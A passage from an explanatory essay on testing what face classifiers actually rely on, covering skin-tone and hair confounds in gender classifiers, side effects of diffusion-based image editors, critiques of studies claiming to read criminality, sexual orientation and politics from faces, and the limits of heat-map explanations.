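where each x is 1 if a face has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient of dark skin equals its average treatment effect on three assumptions. The effects must add up as the formula has them, the formula must include every feature that could be a confounder, and it must leave out any feature that skin tone itself influences. Suppose, for example, that people notice lipstick less on darker skin and so report less makeup. A formula that includes makeup would then credit to makeup part of what skin tone did.

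Error rates must lie between 0 and 1, so in practice the researchers used logistic regression, which applies the same kind of sum to the logarithm of the odds of an error. A coefficient of 0.7 means the feature roughly doubles those odds.

They tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection that aims for a balance of ethnic groups. On a copy of the parliament portraits, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the synthetic faces, both made more errors on women than on men, and among women, more on those with short hair. Hair length made hardly any difference for men, and skin tone had no consistent effect in any group. In the regression, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects on errors, but the effect of skin tone was negligible.

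The comparisons within groups matter more than the regression. Suppose that darkening the skin raised the error rate from 10 to 14 per cent for women and lowered it from 6 to 2 per cent for men, which would happen if dark skin pushed every score towards "male". With equal numbers of women and men, the average error rate would stay at 8 per cent, so the average treatment effect would be zero. A regression without a term for the combination of skin tone and gender could miss such an effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared women with women and men with men, where the two changes could not cancel out, and still found no consistent pattern.

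However, their measurements depend on the population as well as the algorithm, not on the algorithm alone as they claim. An average treatment effect is an average over all the other features, in the proportions in which they occur in the population. If hair length affects errors on women and not on men, its average effect is twice as large in a population that is all women as in one that is half men. The separate effects for women and men are more likely to hold in a new population than the single average, though they still depend on what those women and men look like.

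### Why the two studies differ on hair

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that hair length did not cause the unequal accuracy, while Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that it mattered for women. Both can be right because they did different experiments. Muthukumar and colleagues trained new classifiers on cropped faces without hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues kept the classifier the same and changed the hair in grids of synthetic faces. The second experiment is the one that tests whether a given classifier uses hair.

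The two research teams were also explaining different things. Hair length can affect how a classifier labels many short-haired women but explain little of the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women, because both groups include women with short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that the apparent effect of skin tone in the parliament portraits probably comes from its correlation with hair length. That correlation is unlikely to fully explain the results for IBM's program, because among women whom Muthukumar and colleagues classed as short-haired, accuracy was still 15 points lower for those with dark skin.

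Part of those 15 points could still be due to hair, since "short" covers everything from a shaved head to a bob. Muthukumar and colleagues put 46 per cent of the light-skinned women in that category, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues, using their own copy of the portraits, found almost no light-skinned women with short hair. The two groups evidently defined "short" differently. If the dark-skinned women in Muthukumar's broader category had shorter hair on average than the light-skinned ones, comparing women within it would not have held hair length fixed.

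### Objections to the synthetic test

The grids have confounders too. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, the generator often added a beard, probably because long-haired men in its training photographs tended to have one. The longer hair may have pushed the score towards "female" while the beard pushed it back, so the finding that hair length makes no difference for men is weak. People had rated facial hair, so a regression can at least adjust for it.

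The raters had not been asked about earrings, and the researchers discovered only after collecting the ratings that the generator tended to add them when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, the added earrings would have made dark-skinned women easier to label, and could have concealed a harmful effect of dark skin. The researchers reply that anyone who discovers such a feature can have people rate it, then adjust for it and remove it from the directions. That is a real advantage over photographs of existing people, but it would improve a later experiment without correcting the original one.

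Another possible weakness is that the raters may themselves judge gender by hair. If some raters and the classifier both took a short-haired woman for a man, the test would count the classifier's label as correct. Removing faces whose gender was ambiguous would also remove some of the cases where hair mattered most. Both effects would make the classifiers look less dependent on hair than they are. Balakrishnan and colleagues reply that a synthetic face has no gender apart from the one people see in it, and that the raters mostly agreed with one another. That seems right for this test, as long as "error" means disagreement with a typical observer.

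Another fair objection is that they tested two research models and none of the commercial programs. They chose models that others could rebuild, because a company can change its program without notice, and they note that the models had the same pattern of errors as the commercial programs on the parliament portraits. But the same answers can have different causes, as the networks trained on coloured shapes illustrate. Muthukumar and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the effect of changing skin luminance on a program that IBM was selling. They too found that the change seldom altered the label. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement about skin tone is more convincing than either result alone. Neither study tested the programs of Microsoft or Face++.

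### A harm to a group and the cause of an error

None of this makes the original disparity smaller. A program that mislabels one in six dark-skinned women as men, but only one in seventy light-skinned women, treats the first group worse in practice, whether the visual cause is their skin, their hair or the shape of their lips. A rule that doesn't use skin tone can still harm a dark-skinned group if it misclassifies women with a hairstyle that is common in that group.

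Lawyers similarly distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means that a practice affects one group more than another. Testing a program on portraits of real people can reveal a disparate impact on a population like theirs. Changing only the skin tone in an image is closer to a test for disparate treatment. It does not test for race in general, because ancestry shows in many features besides skin luminance, and a network that uses ethnicity as a cue may rely on any of them.

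How to remove the disparity depends on its cause. Muthukumar and colleagues set out to build a classifier that ignores skin type, but their results suggested that this would achieve little, because skin type already had almost no effect on the output of IBM's program. They recommend training data that vary in ethnicity, profession, culture and wealth. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races. The results on the parliament portraits alone would suggest adding dark-skinned women, but if the cause is hair, photographs of dark-skinned women with long hair would not help much.

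### Face recognition needs pairs of faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues note that extending their method to face recognition is not straightforward. A gender classifier needs one face and one label, but a face-recognition network compares two faces, and it can either wrongly match different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. There is no record of whether two synthetic faces belong to the same person, so an experimenter who lengthens the hair on a synthetic face has to ask people whether they still see the same person, as well as how long the hair looks.

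Findings about gender classifiers can't simply replace such an experiment. Qiu and colleagues compared photographs that a gender classifier had labelled correctly with ones it had mislabelled. When one photograph in a pair showing two different people had the wrong label, face-recognition networks on average rated the pair as less similar, so a false match was less likely. But people whose photographs had a mixture of right and wrong labels were harder to match with themselves. An unusual haircut might therefore make someone less likely to be mistaken for another person but more likely to go unmatched with their own photographs.

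With real photographs, skin tone is also hard to separate from exposure. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in mugshot-style photographs and sorted them from strongly under-exposed to strongly over-exposed. ArcFace, a publicly available face-recognition network, falsely matched 0.33 per cent of pairs of African-American women with normal exposure and 0.49 per cent of under-exposed pairs. For Caucasian women, the rate rose from 0.04 per cent with normal exposure to 0.10 per cent when both photographs were strongly over-exposed. Both too much and too little light seem to remove detail that distinguishes faces.

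Exposure does not account for everything. Even with normal exposure, ArcFace's rate was nine times as high for African-American women as for Caucasian women. Wu and colleagues tested a commercial system on the same photographs, and its rate for African-American women was half its rate for Caucasian women. A lack of information in the pictures therefore does not fully explain why ArcFace had more trouble telling African-American women apart. All these comparisons are observational, and a measurement of brightness cannot distinguish dark skin in good light from lighter skin in poor light.

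### Editors that change more than they should

Since 2020, diffusion models have become the standard tool for editing photographs of real people. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from an image gradually, guided by a description of what the image should contain. To edit a photograph, the program converts it back into noise, then removes the noise again using a changed description. In principle, this would allow the hair-length experiment that Muthukumar and colleagues thought impractical.

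One problem lies in how these programs make an edit strong enough to see. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the description and once without it. The program then uses

prediction without description + ω × (prediction with description − prediction without description)

where a weight ω greater than 1 exaggerates whatever the description contributes. But the description covers every listed feature, including those that are supposed to stay the same. Asking for a smile on a young woman therefore also exaggerates "young" and "woman". In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), by Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, one edit that requested only a smile also made the person look older and added glasses.

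Xia and colleagues reduce these side effects by giving the features to be changed one weight and the remaining features another. They used a separate classifier to measure how much easier each feature became to detect. With strong guidance, an earlier editor made smiles 12.9 points easier to detect, but it also made gender 3.0 points easier to detect. With separate weights, smiles became 13.1 points easier to detect and gender 1.5 points harder. The side effect on gender is smaller but not zero, and the method can protect only features that someone has listed.

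If lengthening a woman's hair in an image also exaggerated her other feminine features, a gender classifier that did not use hair length would still assign a higher probability to her being a woman. The experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the classifier used hair length.

Some image editors reproduce correlations on purpose. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, built one that follows the patterns in CelebA, where hardly any women have beards. It added a beard to a woman in 1.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 74.8 per cent for an older editor. When they used it to make a woman look male, it removed her makeup but left her hair long, because CelebA includes long-haired men. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as a strength because the images stay believable, whereas the older editor's beards looked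 pasted on. For testing what a classifier uses, however, it is a serious drawback, because controlled inputs are meant to break the correlations in the training data and this editor preserves them. The older editor breaks them more often, but a classifier might respond to the pasted edges rather than the beard.

An edit may also make only part of the requested change. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* that this happens with editors built on a ready-made image generator. A classifier that ignores a partial edit may still respond to a complete one, so a null result means little until someone has checked how much the feature changed. They also test an editor by requesting the value that the photograph already has. The editor should return the photograph unchanged, so if a gender classifier gives the result a different score,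 the editing process caused the difference. But an editor can pass this test and still add glasses when someone asks for a smile, so people still need to rate the edited faces, as they did for the synthetic grids, including for features that nobody meant to change.

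## Claims to read criminality, sexual orientation and politics from faces

Since 2016, researchers have reported classifiers that predict criminal records, sexual orientation and political opinions from faces. People can usually check a gender classifier's label by looking at the photograph, but they can't check these predictions that way. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* (2023), among other critiques, compares this work to physiognomy, the old belief that a face reveals a person's character. Its best-known advocate in criminology was Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian doctor who studied the anatomy of hundreds of criminals and concluded that they were born with recognisable features. Criminologists abandoned his theory long ago.

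The new classifiers do beat chance on photographs they have not seen before, so something in the photographs must be associated with the label. But it could be almost anything. If every criminal in a collection wore a black hat and everyone else wore a white one, a classifier could score 100 per cent from the hats alone, as Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. A high score leaves three questions open:

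1. Which cue does the model use? An experimenter can find out by changing a cue in the picture and running the same model again.
2. Is the cue part of the person's anatomy? It might instead come from presentation, such as make-up or a smile, or from the photography, such as the camera and its angle. Photographs taken under identical conditions can help to decide.
3. Why does the cue go with the trait? Experiments on the model can't answer this, because the reason lies in people's bodies and lives.

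### Wanted suspects and company websites

Wu and Zhang's *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) contains the criminality study that started the debate and a reply to its critics. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 who had no facial hair or scars. Of the 730 photographs of criminals, 330 came from published notices about wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. The other 1,126 came from the web. They cut out the faces, shrank them to 80 by 80 pixels, converted them to greyscale and gave them all the same distribution of brightness.

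Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier. The best, a convolutional network, correctly labelled 89.5 per cent of the photographs held back from training. Labelling every man "non-criminal" would have been correct for 60.7 per cent. They then looked for parts of the face that distinguished the two groups and reported three measurements, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column below is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within a group, calculated from the variances they published.

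| Measurement | Criminals, average | Non-criminals, average | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Angle between the lines from the nose tip to the corners of the mouth | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.72 |
| Distance between the inner corners of the eyes | 0.39 | 0.41 | −0.18 |

(Wu and Zhang's text describes the angle as 19.6 per cent smaller for criminals and the curvature as 23.4 per cent larger. Their own averages give these two percentages the other way round. They may not be percentages of any real angle or curve either, since the rescaling could have moved the zero point.)

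A smile would produce the two large differences, because it pulls the corners of the mouth apart, which widens the angle, and straightens the upper lip. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the 2017 lecture course Calling Bullshit, proposes this explanation. It points out that people and companies choose website photographs to make a good impression, while photographs for wanted notices are not chosen for that purpose. The two groups also hardly differ at the inner corners of the eyes, which supports the explanation because a smile hardly moves them.

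*Physiognomy's New Clothes*, by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, also objected to the expressions and the different sources of the photographs, and pointed out that only some of the men wore white collars. None of these critics could test the classifier, because Wu and Zhang had published only six of the photographs and some averaged faces. The classifier plausibly used the smile as a cue, but nobody has confirmed this.

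Wu and Zhang replied that the classifiers were given only the faces, so collars could not have mattered. But they acknowledged they had no information about the men's social and economic position, and guessed that accuracy would fall if they could control for it. They also said they had excluded obvious smiles, though not fainter expressions. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the averaged non-criminal faces, only a more relaxed look. Wu and Zhang thereby conceded the main point, because a relaxed look is also an expression, and if the classifiers relied on it, they were not relying on anatomy.

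### Checks that could not find the confounder

Wu and Zhang had tried hard to rule out some alternative explanations. They added visible random noise to the photographs to mask any traces left by particular cameras, and the network's accuracy fell from 89.5 to 76.9 per cent. Classifiers that used only the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, still scored between 76.8 and 79.3 per cent. This is fair evidence that camera traces were not the only cue. But these tests don't rule out smiling as a cue, because a smile moves the corners of the mouth and adding noise doesn't change their position.

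In another check, they gave the photographs random labels and repeated the training. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as proof that the original classifiers had not overfitted, or merely memorised accidental details of the training photographs. But any classifier should score about 50 per cent on new photographs with random labels, even one that had memorised every training photograph, because nothing in a photograph predicts a random label. The evidence against overfitting is the original classifiers' accuracy on photographs held back from training. Random labels also break the connection between the label and the source of the photograph, so this check could not show whether the original classifiers relied on the source.

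Wu and Zhang also took four casual photographs of each of ten male students and found that the classifiers' answers were consistent more than 83 per cent of the time. A classifier that recognised nothing stable about a student could be about as consistent. They give the chance that a non-criminal tests positive as 7 per cent. If the classifier made that error at random on each photograph, two photographs of the same student would still get the same label with probability 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87. Photographing the same ten students with and without a smile would have been more useful.

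Even a cue in the bones of the face could predict convictions without indicating a criminal character, because judges and juries may react to a defendant's face. Calling Bullshit cites evidence that juries are more likely to convict unattractive people. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as the truth about criminality was "a serious oversight".

They also calculated what a positive result would mean for an ordinary man. With a crime rate of 0.36 per cent, a detection rate of 89 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, the probability that a man with a positive result is a criminal is

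0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 4.4 per cent

They offered this as reassurance about their classifier, but agreed that it is a good reason not to use it. The true figure would be even lower if the classifier had learned to recognise website photographs.

### Labels that coincide with sources

Bowyer and colleagues found the same flaw in a more extreme form in a 2020 study by Hashemi and Hall, who had reported 97 per cent accuracy. The study's 5,000 "criminal" faces all came from one collection of American police photographs, while its 5,000 "non-criminal" faces came from five other collections. The police photographs were scans of printed pictures, originally grey and stored without loss of detail. The others were taken directly from life, originally in colour and stored in a format that discards some detail. A network could have used any of these differences to tell the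 two groups apart. Some of the people in the police photographs had also never been convicted, because American police take such photographs after an arrest. One of the two researchers later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract the study.

To test how well a classifier could do from the source of the pictures alone, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 faces from the same police collection and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of web photographs. They described each picture by the directions of the edges in small squares and trained a simple classifier on 60 per cent of the pictures. It correctly labelled 95.9 per cent of the rest. They then ran it on 689 faces from FERET, another research collection, whose subjects they had no reason to think were criminals. It labelled 63 per cent of these faces "criminal".

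So a crude method can almost match Hashemi and Hall's reported accuracy and still be useless on a third collection. The experiment does not establish which cue Hashemi and Hall's network used. It is even weaker evidence about Wu and Zhang, who took more trouble to equalise their photographs and whose collection Bowyer and colleagues did not test. In both studies, every "criminal" photograph came from one kind of source and every other photograph from a different kind. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study with this design, which seems right.

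They also argue that no such classifier could ever work. If one person were photographed before thinking of a crime, after thinking of it, after committing it, in prison, and after release, there would be no sensible point at which the face should change from "non-criminal" to "criminal". What counts as a crime also varies from place to place, as with marijuana in the United States. This is a strong argument against criminality being a property of a face, but it does not rule out accuracy above chance. Courts convict far more young men than old women, so a classifier that recognised only age and sex would do better than chance in the general population without revealing anything about an individual's character.

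Bowyer and colleagues suggest better experiments, which would compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar people cropped from the same group photograph. They also mention a Cornell University study that took all its photographs from one source and asked people to judge them. The participants' accuracy was above chance, but low.

### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

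Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's 2018 study of sexual orientation had no such obvious difference between sources. They used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public dating profiles and inferred each person's orientation from the gender of the partners they were looking for. VGGFace, a network trained to recognise celebrities, computed an embedding of each face, and a simple classifier predicted orientation from the embedding.

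Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the classifier picked the gay man 81 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. For pairs of women, the figure was 71 per cent. Human judges scored 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women. With five photographs of each person, the classifier's accuracy rose to 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women.

To look for the cue, Wang and Kosinski covered small parts of the photographs one at a time, and found that the output depended mostly on the face rather than the background. But covering an eye hides its make-up and any glasses as well as its shape, and whether such maps of important regions can be trusted is a separate question. They also averaged many faces in each group. The average gay man had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the average straight man, and the differences between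 lesbian and straight women ran the other way.

They offered a biological explanation, the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to unusual exposure to androgens (male hormones) before birth. According to the theory, these hormones also shape the face, so gay men should have more feminine faces and lesbians more masculine ones. Photographs can be consistent with the theory, but they don't show anyone's hormone levels.

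Skin brightness, for example, could differ for reasons other than hormones. The average straight man had a darker face, and Wang and Kosinski mentioned that testosterone can darken the skin. But in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell reported a survey in which men attracted only to women were 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors and slightly more likely to describe their faces as tanned. If the classifier uses brightness, it might therefore be detecting tans from outdoor work. The survey doesn't prove this, but it makes attributing the darker faces to hormones seem hasty.

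### Eyeshadow, glasses and the angle of a selfie

The survey asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Straight women used make-up and eyeshadow more often than lesbians did. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people did, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Among women under 40, those attracted only to men wore contact lenses more often than those attracted to women. Poor eyesight was about equally common in the two groups, so style probably explains part of the difference in glasses. Men under 31 who were attracted only to women were 75 per cent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache than those attracted to men. That gap disappeared among men in their forties, which is more consistent with a difference in fashion than in hormones.

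Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used the answers to make predictions about pairs of women, one straight and one lesbian. If only one of them wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was the straight one. Otherwise they tossed a coin. If a share s of straight women and a share l of lesbians wear eyeshadow, this rule is right with probability

s(1 − l) + ½[sl + (1 − s)(1 − l)] = ½ + (s − l)/2

A gap of about 26 percentage points was enough to make the rule right 63 per cent of the time. Adding six questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised accuracy to 70 per cent, almost the same as the network's 71 per cent. Height, which people don't choose, gave an accuracy of only 51 per cent, although very tall women were several times as common among lesbians.

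Presentation alone therefore predicts women's orientation about as well as the network did from one photograph, but that doesn't mean the network used presentation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report no such figure for men, for whom the network scored 81 per cent.

They attribute the differences in face shape to camera angle. A selfie taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller. If straight men tend to hold the camera low, straight women tend to hold it high, and gay men and lesbians hold it level, the averaged faces would differ in just the way Wang and Kosinski described. The nostrils are also more visible in the averaged faces of straight men and lesbians, which fits this explanation. VGGFace's output was supposed to be unaffected by such things, but Tom White found that it still encoded them. A classifier trained on that output could tell a happy face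 from a neutral one 92 per cent of the time, and it identified the faces turned to the right with no errors in 576 images. Expression and pose can therefore be decoded from the embeddings Wang and Kosinski used, though their classifier did not necessarily rely on either.

Studies of human judges give some support to the emphasis on presentation. In one, people identified gay men from social media photographs with about 58 per cent accuracy, but only 52 per cent when the men's friends had posted the photographs. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* reports a similar drop for wealth, from 57 per cent with dating photographs to 51.5 per cent with standardised ones. A network could still detect something in a standardised photograph that people miss.

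### Kosinski's replies

In a reply to critics quoted in The Conversation's *Gay identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins*, Wang and Kosinski noted that lesbians in their photographs tended to use less eye make-up and wear less revealing clothes. But they thought that face shape mattered most, and their best evidence was a second classifier that used only the positions of facial landmarks. With five photographs per person, it scored 85 per cent for men and 70 per cent for women. The outline of the face alone, which is hard to change by grooming, gave 75 and 63 per cent.

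This excludes eyeshadow and skin colour as explanations for the second classifier's success, but not camera angle or expression, both of which move the landmarks in the picture. Wang and Kosinski pointed out that their method also worked on Facebook photographs of gay men. However, people choose their Facebook photographs too, so switching websites removes the peculiarities of one dating site but not the effects of self-presentation.

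Kosinski also replied that the threat to privacy is real whatever the cue. If software can guess sexual orientation from a profile picture, a hostile government can misuse the software whether it responds to jaws or to glasses. That is correct for photographs that people choose themselves. But the cue affects how far the threat extends. Software that relied on selfie angles would not work on passport photographs, and people could protect themselves by holding the camera differently.

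### Twenty-five coloured squares

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from three dating sites, this time of people from many countries and several ethnic groups. He rebuilt the network-based classifier and the landmark classifier, and added one whose only input was a face blurred to a 5 by 5 grid of single-colour squares. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method got right from one photograph per person.

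| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Kosinski, human judges | 61 | 54 |
| Wang and Kosinski, network | 81 | 71 |
| Leuner, network | 68 | 77 |
| Leuner, landmarks only | 62 | 72 |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares | 63 | 72 |

The blurred pictures were as informative as the landmarks, and for both sexes they were enough to achieve most of the network's advantage over guessing. So a classifier does not need detailed anatomy to do well on dating photographs. Leuner overstates the result a little by saying the blurred pictures contain no information about shape, because even 25 squares can reveal a high forehead or a dark beard. The result also applies to a new classifier rather than to the network itself.

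The cue in the blurred pictures may come from the websites that supplied them rather than from the people shown. All the photographs of straight people in Leuner's collection came from one site. Of the photographs he originally downloaded, about 93 per cent of those of gay women came from a second site, which served only gay women, and about 90 per cent of those of gay men came from a third, which served only gay men. If those two sites attracted people from other countries, or processed pictures differently, the colours would predict the site and therefore the label. This is a milder case of the flaw that Bowyer and colleagues criticised. The first site also supplied nearly 17,000 photographs of gay members before filtering, so someone could repeat the test with photographs from that site alone.

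The way Leuner divided the photographs may also have raised the scores. He describes splitting them at random into training and test sets, and about a fifth of the people had more than one photograph. Unless he kept each person's photographs together, some people appeared in both sets, and VGGFace is very good at recognising people. This would matter most for the higher scores he reports for people with three photographs, 78 per cent for men and 88 per cent for women.

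Leuner tested several of the critics' suggestions. He selected men so that half of each group had facial hair, and a retrained classifier still scored 67 per cent. He got the same result for glasses. Prediction for men therefore did not depend on whether they had a beard or glasses, though the style of either could still differ between the groups. He did not run a similar test for women's make-up.

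Leuner also ran his classifiers on pairs of photographs of three people, among them critics of the original study, who changed their glasses, facial hair or make-up and the camera angle between the two pictures. Each classifier gave both pictures of a person the same label. This did test whether the classifiers causally use these features, but six pictures are very few, and Leuner reports only the labels, not the scores.

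Leuner concluded that head position was not correlated with sexual orientation, but his own figures are less clear. Among men, the correlation with sideways tilt was 0.16. If tilt is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, guessing from tilt alone would get 59 per cent of pairs right, compared with the network's 68. For women, the correlation of 0.10 with the up-and-down angle would give 56 per cent. He had also discarded every photograph with an up-and-down angle of more than 10 degrees, so the correlations in ordinary selfies could be stronger. Sideways tilt can't have helped the landmark classifier, because it doesn't change the distances between landmarks, but the up-and-down angle can change them and so could have helped.

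The replication confirms that dating photographs contain information about orientation, but it weakens the biological explanation because its detailed results differed from the original study's. Wang and Kosinski's classifiers were more accurate for men, while Leuner's were more accurate for women. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in the replication, where the eyes were the best. A hormonal effect on the bones of the face should not depend so much on the dating site. However, the two samples differed in age and ethnicity, and Leuner suggests that some transgender women among the straight women may have made the women easier to classify. The reversal is therefore evidence against a strong, universal difference in face shape, but it does not rule out a small one.

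### Politics in a standardised photograph

In 2021 Kosinski turned to political orientation, using photographs of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. Genetic Literacy Project's *Do you have a conservative face* (2022) notes that he used open-source code and publicly available images, so many others could use the method. Given a liberal and a conservative, the software correctly identified which was which 72 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent when the two people had the same age, gender and ethnicity. Matching on those features removes some important confounders, but beards, glasses, expressions and camera angles could still differ.

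The next study, *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), dealt with most of these. Kosinski and his colleagues photographed 591 people in a laboratory, holding expression, head position and image properties constant and controlling for how people presented themselves. Each person also completed a questionnaire that measured political orientation, and the researchers removed the part of the score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. The software's predictions correlated with the remaining part at 0.22, and human raters' predictions at 0.21.

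These controls exclude selfie angles, smiles, differences between cameras and most of the choices in the survey of 8,000 people, and all the photographs come from one source. This study is therefore much better evidence for a cue in the face itself than any of the earlier studies. A correlation of 0.22 in a sample of this size has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.30, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

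The correlation of 0.22 is small. Its square is 0.048, so the predictions account for about 5 per cent of the variation in political orientation. If we divide people at the middle of the scale, assume normal distributions and pair one person from each half, a correlation of 0.22 means picking the more conservative person correctly in about 60 per cent of pairs. The earlier figure was 69 per cent, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the controls on presentation, because the earlier software had learned from vastly more faces and the two studies measured politics differently.

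The researchers also applied the model from the laboratory to ordinary photographs of 3,401 politicians from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The correlation was about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. Finding a correlation outside the laboratory makes it unlikely that the model had picked up an accident of the original study, such as a change in lighting halfway through. The model is also unlikely to have learned to use smiles or camera angles, because these did not vary in the laboratory photographs, but both vary in pictures of politicians and may have affected its output there.

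The differences that remain after the controls include more than bone structure. Conservatives in the study tended to have larger lower faces, which either a wide jaw or extra weight would produce. A neutral face can also show effects of how a person has lived, such as sun damage, the condition of the teeth and lips, or lines from habitual expressions. Adjusting for broad ethnic categories may leave differences of ancestry within them. Recording body weight would help show whether weight explains the result, and synthetic faces that differ only in jaw width could test whether the model uses that feature.

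The controls also don't explain why the cue and the opinions are correlated. People may treat someone with a heavy jaw as dominant from childhood, and that treatment may influence the person's politics. Region or income could affect both weight and opinions. An inherited trait could affect both the face and the opinions. All three would give the same correlation in the laboratory.

### Personality and pay

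In a 2025 study, business-school professors used software to estimate personality traits from the faces in graduates' LinkedIn photographs, and found that the estimates helped to predict the business-school graduates' pay and careers. Critics of the study included the writer Cory Doctorow, who discussed it in *Business school professors trained an AI to judge workers' personalities* (2025).

On the second question, this is weaker than the laboratory study of politics, because people choose their LinkedIn photographs with employers in mind. The photograph of a graduate who can afford a good photographer, or who knows how a banker is supposed to look, may reflect background rather than personality. Controlling for age, ethnicity or attractiveness would not remove such signals.

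Pay is also a poor check on whether the estimates measure personality. If recruiters prefer faces that look conscientious, and the software has learned to recognise the same look, its estimates would predict salaries even if the look had no connection with how hard anyone worked. To tell whether the estimates measure personality or only the look recruiters prefer, researchers would need standardised photographs, personality scores from people who know the graduates well, and a measure of performance from someone who has never seen their faces.

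## Whether heat maps show which part of a face a model used

Wang and Kosinski covered parts of dating photographs to find out which regions their classifier depended on. Researchers usually display the results of such an experiment as a heat map, a coloured overlay that is brightest over the regions that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. A heat map is therefore meant to show which regions the model causally used, and it can be wrong.

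### Gradients and covers

Suppose that a face-recognition network compares photographs x and y, and that s(x, y) is the similarity of their embeddings. A gradient map gives each pixel p of x the importance

G(p) = ∂s(x, y)/∂x_p

where x_p is the pixel's brightness. This is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter, and back-propagation computes it for all the pixels at once. An occlusion map instead covers one region r at a time and records how far the score falls:

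I(r) = s(x, y) − s(x_r, y)

where x_r is the photograph with that region covered.

Both kinds of map can miss inputs that a network uses, even in the six-input symmetry network. For the symmetric pattern 101101, if the two hidden units have equal biases, the gradient is almost exactly zero at every input, because a small change raises one unit's activity as much as it lowers the other's. But flipping any one input turns the output off. An occlusion map that sets each input to 0 in turn marks the first, third, fourth and sixth inputs as important, but misses the second and fifth because they were already 0.

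### Three readings of a lower match score

In a hypothetical example, a face recognition system gives two photographs of the same woman a match score of 0.72, and it reports a match for any score above 0.40. Covering her eyes with a grey bar in one photograph lowers the score to 0.45, so the eyes get an importance of 0.27. The obvious interpretation is that the network used her eyes.

But the bar is also an unfamiliar input, and its sharp edges might disturb the embedding wherever it was placed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* shows how large such effects can be. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ordinary photographs with the average colour reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on equally damaged pictures reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information was still there. An experimenter can check whether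 the bar itself is responsible by putting it across the cheeks instead, or by replacing the woman's eyes with someone else's.

Other regions may also partly compensate, in which case 0.27 is too low. Suppose that covering the nose alone gives a score of 0.62, and covering both the nose and the eyes gives 0.15. With the nose hidden, covering the eyes lowers the score by 0.47. A map made by covering one region at a time would not show this larger drop.

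Faces contain enough redundant information to make compensation likely. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on small patches of faces. A network that received only the central quarter of the picture verified identities about as well as one that received the whole picture. This result doesn't show how much a network trained on whole faces relies on each part.

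*Found in Translation* (2025) describes a method that covers named regions of the face, such as the eyes, instead of arbitrary squares. For one pair with a score of 0.94, its map marked the eyes as dissimilar and the rest of the face as similar. But the paper warns that altering one patch may change how a network processes the whole face, in which case part of the change in score can't be attributed to any single region.

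### The inpainting game

Nobody knows what the correct map is for an ordinary pair of photographs. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, therefore built test cases in which they knew where the difference was. In one such case, A and B are photographs of the same man. A program copies B, erases the nose in the copy and paints in a different one, leaving the rest unchanged. If a network scores A as more similar to B than to the copy, the difference in score can only come from the nose region. A mapping method receives all three pictures and has to mark the pixels in A that make it more similar to B than to the copy.

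To score the map, the researchers also repainted the nose in A, but did not give this version to the mapping method. They replaced the marked pixels in A with pixels from the repainted version and checked whether the network now matched the result more closely to the altered identity. Marked pixels outside the repainted region counted as false alarms. This scoring is fairer than counting correctly marked pixels, because some pixels of a nose matter more than others.

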